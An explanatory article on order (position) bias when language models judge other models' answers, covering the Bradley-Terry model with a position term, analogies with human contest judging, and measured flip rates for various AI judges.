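# Correcting order effects when language models grade other models' outputs

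## How AI judges compare answers, and what an order effect is

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers written by other language models. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge's verdict on two answers can change when their order is reversed. A change caused by order alone is an order effect, usually called position bias in AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 AI judges in more than 150,000 evaluations and concluded that chance does not explain the bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) still found it when four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with ties ruled out. Each judge contradicted itself in 24% to 53% of the pairs by choosing the answer in the same position both times, even though the answers had been swapped.

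### Why models grade models

Human graders are slow and expensive, and models produce far more text than people could compare. AI judges do the comparing instead in three main settings.

Some leaderboards use AI judges to compare answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how one called GDPval-AA works. Models carry out 220 professional tasks and submit files. In each match, one of three frontier models receives two submissions for the same task, labelled A and B at random, and judges which one responds better. The accumulated results determine each model's rating.

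Judges also choose among several answers that a single model wrote to the same question, so that the system can return only the best. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which several AI verifiers vote on each match between two candidates, and the system returns the winner of the final.

The most far-reaching use of AI judges is labelling preference data, which records which of two answers to a prompt a judge found better. Developers train models on these records. People supplied the labels at first, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested language models in their place. It found that presentation order could affect the label, especially when the labelling model was small. More recently, *FinTrace* (2026) used a judge to build preference data for models that use software tools for financial tasks. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared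 each attempt by the model in training with a reference solution, and the training set included only the pairs in which it preferred the reference.

An order effect on a leaderboard misleads whoever reads the leaderboard. In preference data it can become part of what the next model learns.

### One answer, two answers, or a list

AI judges use three formats. In the pointwise format, the judge sees one answer and grades it. In the pairwise format, it sees two answers together and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. In the listwise format, it sees three or more answers together and ranks them or picks the best one.

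Pointwise grading takes little compute, since eight answers need only eight grades. These grades can still yield preference data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the language model's developers had a judge score several candidate answers to each prompt one at a time, then recorded the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

Judging answers in pairs takes more model calls than scoring each answer separately. Eight answers make 28 different pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Sorting shortcuts that skip most of the pairs are risky, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging agrees better with human graders because the judge can measure each answer against the other. The paper also lists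 two drawbacks, position bias and a stronger pull towards surface traits such as length and tone. A knockout tournament needs only seven matches for eight answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers both a full round robin and a knockout, because its judge accepts exactly two answers at a time.

Some evaluations mix formats. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark, judges check single submissions against pass/fail criteria, but compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and quality of presentation, for which pass/fail criteria are hard to write.

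Order can also affect pointwise grading, even though the judge sees only one answer at a time. A judge using a scoring guide picks a grade from an ordered list of descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the descriptions for six judges on four datasets and found a position bias specific to each judge. The bias was large enough to change rankings and top picks even where the average correlation with human scores barely moved.

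Unlike other judging biases, an order effect can be detected without an independent measure of how good the answers are. Swapping two answers leaves every word of them unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the order. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews several other biases, including a tendency for judges to favour their own writing and to mark down text in less common languages. To show that a judge overrates its own writing, a researcher needs some independent idea of how good that writing is.

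### Reward models with and without slots

A reward model is trained on preferences, and its output is used to train another model. *GRAM* (2025) describes the two main designs.

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. It is trained on labelled pairs of answers, but it scores each answer separately, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Because each input contains only one answer, the order of the answers can't affect their scores.

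The labels used to train the scalar model, however, can carry an order effect. If the judge that labelled the pairs favored the first slot, and answers from one source, such as the reference solutions, always came first, those answers would win more often than they deserved. Because the scalar model has no information about slots, it could account for the extra wins only by giving higher scores to whatever sets those answers apart, such as their phrasing or layout. If the order were random, no feature of the text would be correlated with the first slot, so the model would not learn to reward such features because of the judge's bias. This is why it matters that *FinTrace* randomized which solution appeared as "Response A".

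A pairwise reward model reads two answers in one prompt, so one has to come first. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the results of several such models changed when the two answers were swapped. The reward model used to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each answer a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. Even the individual scores come from a prompt containing both answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the developers countered position bias by adding a copy of each training example with the answers swapped.

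Scalar models have no slots for whole answers, but they can still be biased by the order of options within a single text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five scalar reward models texts that contained a list of options, and moved the correct option around within the list. All five showed a statistically significant position bias. Because the list is inside the text being scored, neither the labelling order nor a swap of two whole answers would reveal this bias.

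### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

To measure how much harm an order effect does, and how much of it a remedy undoes, we need a scale on which the effects of quality and position can be added. Probabilities work poorly because they cannot go above 100%, so the usual choice is log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73.1% to 1, and 88.1% to 2. Negative values mirror these, so log-odds of −1 correspond to 26.9%. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

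The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a single score and sets the log-odds that one item beats another equal to the difference of their scores:

Pr(i beats j) = σ(score of i − score of j)

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and researchers have since applied it to journal citations, wine tasting and university rankings. The model implies that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. This strong assumption allows one number per item to summarize thousands of comparisons.

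GDPval-AA computes its ratings with this model and counts a tie as half a win for each side. The standard training rule for scalar reward models uses the same equation to adjust the scores until their differences predict the labels as well as possible.

The basic form of the equation includes only the two items, not the order in which they appeared.

### A judge with a slot preference

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a method for ranking models from AI verdicts, use a version that makes room for it. Take an answer whose quality exceeds its rival's by x (a negative x means that the answer is worse). The judge has a sensitivity γ, which sets how strongly its log-odds respond to the quality gap, and a position term β, which is the amount that the first slot adds to the log-odds. The probability that the judge prefers the answer is then

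σ(γx + β) if the answer is in the first slot,

σ(γx − β) if the answer is in the second slot.

The minus sign is there because the rival is now in the first slot and gets the bonus. A judge with β = 0 has no order effect, and a negative β means the judge favours the second slot.

As a running example, let γ = 1, x = 1 and β = 1. Without an order effect, the better answer would win σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. With the order effect, it wins σ(2) = 88.1% of the time from the first slot and σ(0) = 50% of the time from the second. The 50% arises because, at these values, the advantage of the first slot equals the quality gap, so the two cancel when the worse answer comes first.

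The same judge behaves differently on closer and on more lopsided pairs:

| Quality gap x | Better answer wins, no order effect | From the first slot | From the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal answers) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1 (running example) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 88.1% |

The slot preference is clearest in the top row, where the two answers are equal in quality. The judge picks the first answer 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9% of the time. The difference between these figures is the net first-slot preference, D, which equals tanh(β/2), or 0.46 here. D ranges from −1, for a judge that always picks the second of two equal answers, to 1, for a judge that always picks the first. A judge that picked the first of two equal answers 90% of the time would have D = 0.8.

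The swing between slots shrinks from 46 percentage points at the top of the table to 10 at the bottom, although β stays the same. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the quality gap strongly affects position bias. They also found that the bias varies a good deal between judges and between tasks, so using a single β for all of a judge's work is a simplification, but a useful one. On four datasets of real AI verdicts, Liu and colleagues predicted unseen verdicts better once they gave each judge its own position term.

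### Blur and bias

An order effect can do two kinds of harm, and which one occurs depends on who gets the favoured slot.

Suppose first that a coin toss decides the order of every comparison. In the running example, the better answer wins 88.1% of the time in half the comparisons and 50% in the other half, or 69.0% overall, when it should win 73.1%. The labels are noisier, and the quality gap they imply shrinks from 1 to about 0.80 on the log-odds scale. No source of answers gains from this. Two equally good answers still split their matches evenly, and the better of two unequal answers still wins more than half. But collecting more labels does not undo the shrinkage, because a larger sample only estimates the 69.0% more precisely.

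Suppose model A's answers always come first and model B's always come second. If the models are equally good, A wins 73.1% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit without a position term turns that into a lead of 1 for A. An unbiased judge would produce the same lead if A really were better by 1, so the verdicts alone can't distinguish position bias from a difference in quality. If B is actually better by 0.5, it still wins only 37.8% of the comparisons and ranks below A. The error is smaller when the order is less lopsided. If A comes first in 70% of comparisons, two equal models split their matches 59 to 41, which gives A a false lead of about 0.37. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes this risk in model evaluation, warning that a model whose response happens to come first may systematically get better marks.

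Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar distinction for human raters working under stress. Independent errors centred on a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction can remain and enter the reward model. They offer this as a hypothesis about people and do not demonstrate the effect, but the statistical argument also applies to slots. Liu and colleagues prove a version of it for AI judges. When every comparison is equally likely to appear in either order, the largest part of the distortion in the fitted scores and sensitivities cancels, though a smaller part can remain. The balance has to hold within each judge and each comparison, so giving each model the first slot equally often in total does not guarantee the cancellation.

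Researchers correct order effects in three ways. Randomization chooses the order of each comparison at random, with equal probability, so that no source of answers is consistently in the favoured position. Judging in both orders shows the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and combines the two results. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* averaged them. Post-hoc adjustment estimates the order effect from the collected verdicts and removes it by calculation. *DIAL* (2026) does this with a Bradley-Terry model that includes display order, an extension that statisticians had published by 1977.

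## What research on contests and sports found about order

Order effects in human judging take three forms. Marks can drift over a long contest, so late performers score higher or lower than early ones. In a neighbour effect, the mark for one performance depends on the performance just before it. When only two sides meet, the side that goes first or plays at home may have an advantage. The evidence for all three is uneven. Some effects appeared in many contests, others disappeared when researchers collected more data, and a few run in opposite directions in different places.

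### Drift along a sequence

In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) tested whether a musician's final rank in the Belgian contest for violinists and pianists depended on the day of the performance. They found that it did, especially among pianists. Those who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to.

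The organizers draw lots for the order, so stronger players are no more likely to play later. Over many contests, early and late performers should therefore be equally good on average, and any lasting gap between their marks must come from the order. Figure skating only sometimes sets the order this way. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, report that some competitions draw lots for the whole field in the first of two segments, while others group skaters by world standing and let the better groups skate later. In the second segment, the leaders skate last. High marks for late skaters are therefore evidence of an order effect only when lots are drawn for the whole field.

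Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied the Eurovision Song Contest both when juries marked each song straight after hearing it and when they waited until all the songs were over. Marks rose steadily with position under both procedures. She found the same pattern at World and European figure skating championships. Her follow-up with more skating data confirmed it and found that skaters who drew a late start in the first round also scored better in the second. The advantage of a lucky draw can carry over because a better first-round mark earns a later start in the next round.

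*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) proposes a statistical correction for drift in scores during judging. It cites an estimate that skating one position later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Fields usually have 10 to 20 skaters, so starting three to five positions later moves a skater up roughly one place.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, examined 12 years of New Wave, a contest for young pop singers who perform in an order drawn by lot. After every song, 10 to 15 judges hold up score cards. With start positions and final ranks both put on a scale from 0 to 100, moving from the first position to the last improved a singer's expected rank by 18.6 points, or almost three places in a field of 16. The estimate fell only to 16.1 when the researchers left out the opening singers,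 whom the judges could not compare with anyone. However, order explained just 3.5% of the variation in ranks.

The Eurovision data had to end in 2012 because producers have arranged the songs since 2013 to make a better show. Among the 101 entries in the finals of 2009 to 2012, later songs did somewhat better with television voters (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation for professional juries was 0.14, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

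Drawing the performance order at random lets researchers show that order affects marks, but not that the judges are responsible, because order also affects the performers. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya concede that late contestants watch the early ones and may try harder as a result.

Economists have also used the random draw for playing order as a natural experiment. In *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?*, Ginsburgh and van Ours tested whether a high placing at the Queen Elisabeth piano competition helps a pianist's career, or whether the top pianists would have succeeded anyway. Comparing winners with losers can't settle this, since winners are probably better pianists. But some pianists place higher only because they drew a good slot, and if they go on to better careers, the placing itself must have helped. Across eleven competitions, Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a high placing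 did help pianists' careers.

Order can also change the size of another bias. Skating judges give skaters from their own country higher marks than the rest of the panel does. Under an open draw, Liu and Shen estimated this premium at 1.99% of the scoring scale for the first skater and 1.29% for the last. They suggest that a judge who marks a compatriot early can't yet tell how many extra points would matter. A correction that handled order and favouritism separately would not account for this interaction.

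### Contests where going late did not help

In one part of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, the judges taste the contestants' versions of the same dish without knowing who baked which. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted and that the last dish had no advantage. Blind tasting rules out favouritism towards a known baker, but it does not by itself make the order random.

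In *Sweetest of Studies*, an article published by Reimão's university, Stumm says she got the idea when she noticed the first dessert winning more often than the others. A pattern spotted in a set of results will usually look strong when tested on those same results, so the better evidence is that the researchers found it again in other English-speaking versions of the show.

In elite gymnastics finals, starting later raised women's execution scores but not men's. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) covers 862 men's and 572 women's routines from finals at European Championships, World Championships and Olympics between 2009 and 2017. The starting order in these finals is drawn by lot, and the researchers checked that it was unrelated to how well the gymnasts had qualified. On execution scores with a maximum of 10, women gained between 0.01 and 0.03 points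 for each later position, or 0.07 to 0.21 points between the first and last of eight.

Gaps of that size occasionally matter. On the balance beam at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor, who performed second, and Aly Raisman, who performed last, tied for third place, and Raisman took the medal on her execution score. Joustra and colleagues can't say whether the women's result comes from the judges or the gymnasts. They suggest it may arise because women's routines are also marked for artistry, which leaves more room for opinion.

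Later research supports the men's result. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, studied men's gymnastics finals at three Olympics and nine World Championships and found no overall link between start order and rank or medals. On the pommel horse, however, gymnasts in the second half of the order had higher execution scores and won more medals. This exception may be luck, because men compete on six apparatus, and six independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time when order has no effect.

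Mercier and Heiniger, who built the statistical tools that the international gymnastics federation uses to monitor its judges, consider the known biases in the sport reasonably small. (Their paper, also called *Judging the Judges*, is unrelated to Shi and colleagues' work on AI.) They point out that combining several judges' marks reduces a bias. This helps less with order effects than with most biases, because the whole panel watches the gymnasts in the same sequence, and any tendency that all the judges share remains in the average. The same would be true of several AI judges that read two answers in the same order.

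### Neighbour effects

The best-known evidence for neighbour effects comes from gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics. *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) found that a gymnast tended to score higher after a good performance by the previous gymnast and lower after a poor one. Psychologists call this assimilation. The opposite is a contrast effect, in which a good predecessor makes the next performer look worse. The paper's laboratory studies with students and experienced judges produced assimilation when participants saw two athletes as similar and contrast when they saw them as different.

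The Olympic evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because the order in 2004 was not random. Gymnastics coaches often send their best performer last. Good gymnasts then tend to follow other good gymnasts, so their scores will be similar even if the previous performance does not influence the judges. When Joustra and colleagues tested for the effect in finals with a random order, they found no relationship between a gymnast's score and the previous gymnast's, for men or women.

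Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation but found contrast. He used 3,872 marks from the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, where a computer had randomised the diving order. When he analysed each round separately, pairs scored better after a poor dive and worse after a good one. The marks had first seemed to show assimilation because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, which clusters high marks in the early rounds. Some of the contrast may be arithmetic, since whoever follows the best of the eight pairs in a round must be weaker. Even with unbiased judges, a random order would give an average correlation of roughly −0.14 between consecutive scores.

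*Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (McGee, 2025) reports that diving's governing body warns judges against marking a diver up for following a good performance. If Kramer is right that the bias runs the other way in synchronized diving, judges who try to compensate would make their error worse.

Essay marking is the human task closest to grading a model's written answers, and it is also subject to order effects. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments that found a contrast effect, in which mediocre essays received higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Those experiments mostly used inexperienced raters who marked only a few essays. The paper's own analysis found the opposite effect, assimilation, in which an essay's mark is pulled toward the marks of the essays before it.

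### First movers and home sides

In a football penalty shootout, two teams take turns to kick, and the same team normally goes first in every round. In 2010, Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta reported that the first team won about 60% of the time. A plausible explanation was that the second team is often trying to catch up, and the pressure makes its players miss. More than 90% of the players and coaches surveyed for the study also said they would rather kick first.

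Pipke (2025), in *No evidence of first-mover advantage in a large sample of penalty shootouts*, describes how the 60% estimate changed as samples grew. The original estimate came from 129 shootouts. A larger study of 540 shootouts, including those 129, put the figure at about 53%, which was no longer statistically significant. Pipke then gathered 7,116 shootouts and found that the first team had won 50.2% of them. When the sides are equal, chance alone can easily move the result by eight or nine percentage points in a sample of 129, but rarely by more than about one in a sample of 7,116.

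Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, so Pipke also calculated the largest effect his data could not rule out, which was a departure of 1.6 percentage points from 50%. Expressed as the position term β, the early estimate of 60% is 0.41 and Pipke's upper limit is about 0.06. The judge in the running example has β = 1, much larger than either.

Since 2003, the team that wins the coin toss has been able to choose whether to kick first, so the order is no longer random. In one set of 96 shootouts that Pipke cites, first kickers had no significant advantage, but teams that won the toss won about 60% of the shootouts. If captains choose the order that suits their team, the average over all first kickers could hide an effect of order. Csató and Petróczy (2026), in *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?*, add that Pipke's mixed sample does not rule out an advantage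 in some narrower group of matches. They found no effect of kicking order or of playing at home in one such group, 268 shootouts in European club competitions. A sample that small could miss a modest effect, though. In a simulation they cite, the first team had a real advantage, but samples of 540 shootouts detected it only 56.5% of the time.

Playing first does help in chess, where White moves first. Pipke cites a study of matches in which lots decided the colours and both players had White equally often. The player who had White in the first game still won about 60% of the matches, probably because an early lead puts pressure on the opponent in later games.

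Home advantage is the nearest sporting parallel to a slot preference, and a term like β can represent it. In skating, Liu and Shen found that the bonus for skating at home came from the guest judges rather than the home country's judge, so their explanation of favouritism towards compatriots can't account for it. The bonus might instead reflect the crowd's influence or the skater's familiarity with the rink.

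Shootouts also show why an order effect needs measuring before anyone corrects it. If an organizer had trusted the 60% figure and subtracted 0.41 from the first team's log-odds when there was no real advantage to remove, the adjustment would have given the second of two equal teams a false 60 to 40 lead. Football's rule-makers tried a different kicking order in 2017 and 2018, then dropped it. When an effect is doubtful, changing the order is safer than adjusting the results because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the effect's size.

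### Why judges might drift

Memory is one proposed cause of order effects, but Bruine de Bruin's results fit this explanation poorly. People recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, so judges who mark from memory after the last performance could favor both ends of the sequence. In her results, marks rose steadily instead of dipping in the middle, and they rose in much the same way when judges marked each performance immediately and had little to remember. She suggests that judges form an impression of each performer immediately, even when they don't announce marks until the end.

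Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, propose that judges avoid extreme marks early in a series. For example, if a professor gives an A to the first student she examines, she has no higher grade left for a better student later. If she fails the first student, she must fail everyone who does equally badly to be consistent. A middling grade avoids both problems. Once she has seen enough students to know how performances should map onto grades, she can use the whole scale. Unkelbach and Memmert call this process calibration.

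Calibration predicts that going late helps strong performers but hurts weak ones, because the judge becomes more willing to fail people. Unkelbach and Memmert tested this with recordings of real oral exams, placing the same recording first or fifth in a series of six. Good exams never received an A in first position but received one 11.5% of the time in fifth. Poor exams received an F 22.4% of the time in first position and 30.6% in fifth.

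In one experiment, football referees gave fewer yellow cards when they judged fouls as part of a single match. They watched ten fouls, each of which experts thought had about an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who judged the fouls as one match, in chronological order, gave cards for 36.4% of them, while those who judged each foul separately, in random order, gave cards for 47.3%. Merely expecting a series may also make judgments less extreme. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, everyone judged the same gymnastics performance, but 21 people expected it to be the only one and 20 expected more to follow. Twelve of the first group rated it "good" or "bad" rather than "average", compared with five of the second. The groups were small, but comparison with an earlier performance can't explain the gap because nobody had seen one.

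Other accounts do rely on comparison. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe one based on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky. In this account, a judge who compares a new performance with an earlier one gives more weight to the features of the new one. Strengths found only in the new performance therefore count for more than strengths found only in the earlier one. This favours later performers at a prestigious contest, where most distinctive features are strengths. Among weak performers, most distinctive features would be faults, so later performers would be at a disadvantage.

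On both accounts, a late position can help or hurt an entry, depending on its quality. This is a problem for any correction that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each position, as the single β in the running example does. Neither account predicts the Bake Off judges' preference for the first dish.

Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that judges could remedy calibration either by marking everyone at the end or by treating each performance as a separate case. They have preliminary evidence for marking at the end, but Bruine de Bruin found drift at Eurovision even when the juries marked that way. The referee experiment supports treating cases separately, although human judges find it hard to forget the previous performance.

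### Ranking the same images twice

One way to isolate the effect of order is to have the same judges assess the same items in two orders. Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, tried this with students in Warsaw. The students saw eight landscape pictures for 30 seconds each and then scored them from 1 to 8 without ties. After a break, they saw the same pictures with new labels and in a different order, and scored them again. The break was 40 minutes for two groups of 19 students and five weeks for a third group of 11.

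Bindas and colleagues combined each group's scores under six voting rules. One added up points for rank. Others trimmed or capped extreme scores, or excluded jurors who disagreed with the rest. The researchers compared the two group rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the six rules, tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.43 in the first experiment, from 0.71 to 0.89 in the second, and from −0.15 to 0 in the third. They conclude that order affected the first and third groups, and that all the voting rules are vulnerable to it.

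The experiment does not support that conclusion. No group ranked the pictures twice in the same order, so we cannot tell how much the students would have changed their minds anyway, particularly after five weeks. The researchers also treated a correlation that was not statistically significant as a sign of an order effect. With only eight pictures, even a correlation of 0.43 is not significant, so this test would find "order effects" in rankings that agree fairly well. The researchers attribute the high marks for the picture shown last in the first showing to its position. But it may simply have been the best picture, since in the third experiment it also won the second round under every rule, when it was shown fifth.

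The results suggest that the choice of voting rule mattered little. The rules differed much less from one another than the three groups did, and excluding unusual jurors did not make the two rankings agree any better than plain addition did.

### Which human contests resemble AI judging

A pairwise AI judge is like a taster with two samples, one of which has to come first, or a referee at a match where one side is at home. A listwise judge is more like a skating panel with a drawn start order. Each answer has a position in a longer sequence and may also be affected by its neighbours, so a single number for the effect of coming first won't describe the order effect. A pointwise judge, which grades each answer in a separate call, is like the referees who judged each foul on its own.

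A skating judge remembers the previous skater, gets tired, and knows that more are coming, whereas a model that grades each answer in a separate call has no memory of earlier calls and doesn't tire. If each call contains one answer and no mention of others, the model has nothing to compare it with and no reason to save the top grade. Drift and neighbour effects can return when a developer puts many answers into one prompt, or has the model grade them one after another in a single conversation. Even then, the human causes may not apply, and we can't use the human results to predict which position a model will favour.

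Unlike written answers, performers can react to their place in the order. A gymnast may try harder after seeing the score to beat, and a footballer may miss under pressure, so even a random draw leaves some doubt about whether an order effect comes from the judging. A researcher can also show an AI judge the same answers in reverse order immediately, without the five-week wait that would let a human judge forget the first showing.

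## How strongly AI judges are swayed by order

Reversing the order of two answers changes an AI judge's choice in fewer than one pair in ten in some tests and in more than half in others. Some of this range reflects real differences between judges and tasks, but some comes from how researchers measure the effect. The most common measure, the flip rate, doesn't distinguish a judge that favors one position from a judge that chooses at random.

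### Measuring the effect

A judge flips on a swap pair when it picks the same slot in both orders, and so chooses a different answer each time. The flip rate is the share of swap pairs where the judge flips. Some papers report consistency instead, which is 100% minus the flip rate when the judge can't call a tie.

Flips can happen without any order effect. An unbiased judge guessing between two equally good answers picks the first slot twice in 25% of swap pairs and the second slot twice in another 25%, so it flips half the time. The judge in the running example, with β = 1, picks the first of two equal answers 73.1% of the time, so it picks the first slot twice in 53% of swap pairs and the second slot twice in 7%. Its flip rate of 61% is only 11 points above the unbiased judge's, but about 88% of its flips favour the first slot, compared with half of the unbiased judge's.

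| Judge and quality gap | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, equal answers | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| β = 1, equal answers | 53% | 7% | 61% |
| β = 0, quality gap of 2 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 21% |
| β = 1, quality gap of 2 | 26% | 3% | 29% |

When one answer is much better, the biased judge flips only 29% of the time, less often than the unbiased judge does on equal answers. So comparing flip rates from different sets of answers can't show which judge has the stronger slot preference. The ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips is a better guide because, in this model, it equals e^(2β) at every quality gap. With β = 1, the ratio is about 7.4.

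If researchers know which answer is better, they can compare a judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first with its accuracy when that answer comes second. The difference equals the share of first-slot flips minus the share of second-slot flips, because verdicts that stay the same after the swap count equally towards both accuracies. Half the difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies is a rough estimate of β. In the running example, the accuracies are 88.1% and 50%, so their log-odds are 2 and 0 and the estimate is 1. The estimate is too small when the quality gap varies a lot between pairs.

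The 50% flip rate for an unbiased judge assumes that it guesses afresh each time. Researchers can check this by sending the judge the same prompt repeatedly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used AI models to replicate political science studies, did so with 493 comparisons and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so randomness explains few of those flips. Although the two flip rates were similar, the model leaned towards the statement shown second in the first study and had almost no lean in the other.

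Order effects can be measured in more detail when judges grade how strongly they prefer an answer. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts to a scale from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If a judge gives +2 in one order and +1 after the swap, half the sum, 1.5, is its preference for the first slot, and half the difference, 0.5, is its preference for the answer that was originally in that slot. Of three judges, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly towards the second slot but still responded to quality, whereas Nemotron's verdicts mostly reflected a preference for the first slot.

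The way researchers read a verdict can also distort the result. One method saves compute by using only the probabilities of the judge's first token (the first word or piece of a word in its reply) instead of having the judge write the reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared this method with written replies on 924 pairs for which the judge did not open with a clear verdict. The flip rate was 89.7% with the first-token method and 47.5% with written replies. The choice of method changed the judges' accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would usually not reveal the problem.

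### Results from 2024 models to late 2026

Shi and colleagues used two sets of questions, MT-Bench for general tasks and DevBench for software development. Each judge compared answers from a range of models with those from a fixed baseline, in both orders. On MT-Bench, where ties were not allowed, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent, at 82%, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the least consistent, at 57%. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23% on DevBench, with a strong bias towards the answer shown second.

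Shi and colleagues also repeated some prompts three times and recorded how often the judge gave its most common verdict. Capable judges generally scored above 0.85, which the researchers take as evidence that the bias is not random. But with two options and three trials, a coin toss would average 0.75, so 0.85 is weak evidence. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all scored at least 0.95, which is much more convincing.

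These models are now old, but newer ones are not reliably better. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) posted on X in April, judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. When the order changed, the median model switched its preference on 45% of the pairs for which it made a clear choice. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%.

Since the two versions are nearly the same, an unbiased judge that guessed would flip about half the time, so the 45% median is not by itself evidence of an order effect. The direction of the choices is better evidence. On average, the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time, and they rated stories 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale when they came first. GPT-5.4's 66% flip rate is also hard to explain by guessing, because independent verdicts without a slot preference can't produce a long-run rate above 50%. For equal answers,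 the flip rate is (1 + D²)/2, where D is the share of first-slot picks minus the share of second-slot picks. A judge with a 66% flip rate would then pick one of the slots about 78% of the time.

Models could also decline to choose between the stories, which can make a judge look less swayed by order than it is. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%.

Order also matters when one answer is objectively wrong. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 pairs of mathematical proofs, most of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One proof in each pair was correct and the other was not. The benchmark is meant for choosing reward models, but it also tests general-purpose models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second.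 Ulusan and colleagues also report how often each judge was right in both orders, and subtracting that figure from the two accuracies gives the split between the slots:

| Judge | Accuracy, correct proof first | Accuracy, correct proof second | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 30.0% | 18.9% |
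| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 22.6% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 85.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o flipped on 53% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35%, but GPT-4o's accuracy differed less between the two orders because its flips were split more evenly between favoring the first proof and favoring the second. Much of its inconsistency looks like guessing. The small theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked whichever proof came first in most cases, so testing it only with the correct proof first would give a misleading accuracy of 94.9%. A judge can also have a low flip rate and still be useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same answer in both orders 98.4% of the time but was never right in both.

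In *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model judged which of two edits of the same video better conveyed a given message. (The paper is inconsistent about which Gemini model it was.) One edit came from a professional and the other from Gemini 3 Pro. The professional's edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, a difference of 35.4 percentage points, which gives a β of about 0.8. Three runs in the same order agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time, so a researcher who always showed the professional's edit first could repeat the test and keep finding that the professionals won.

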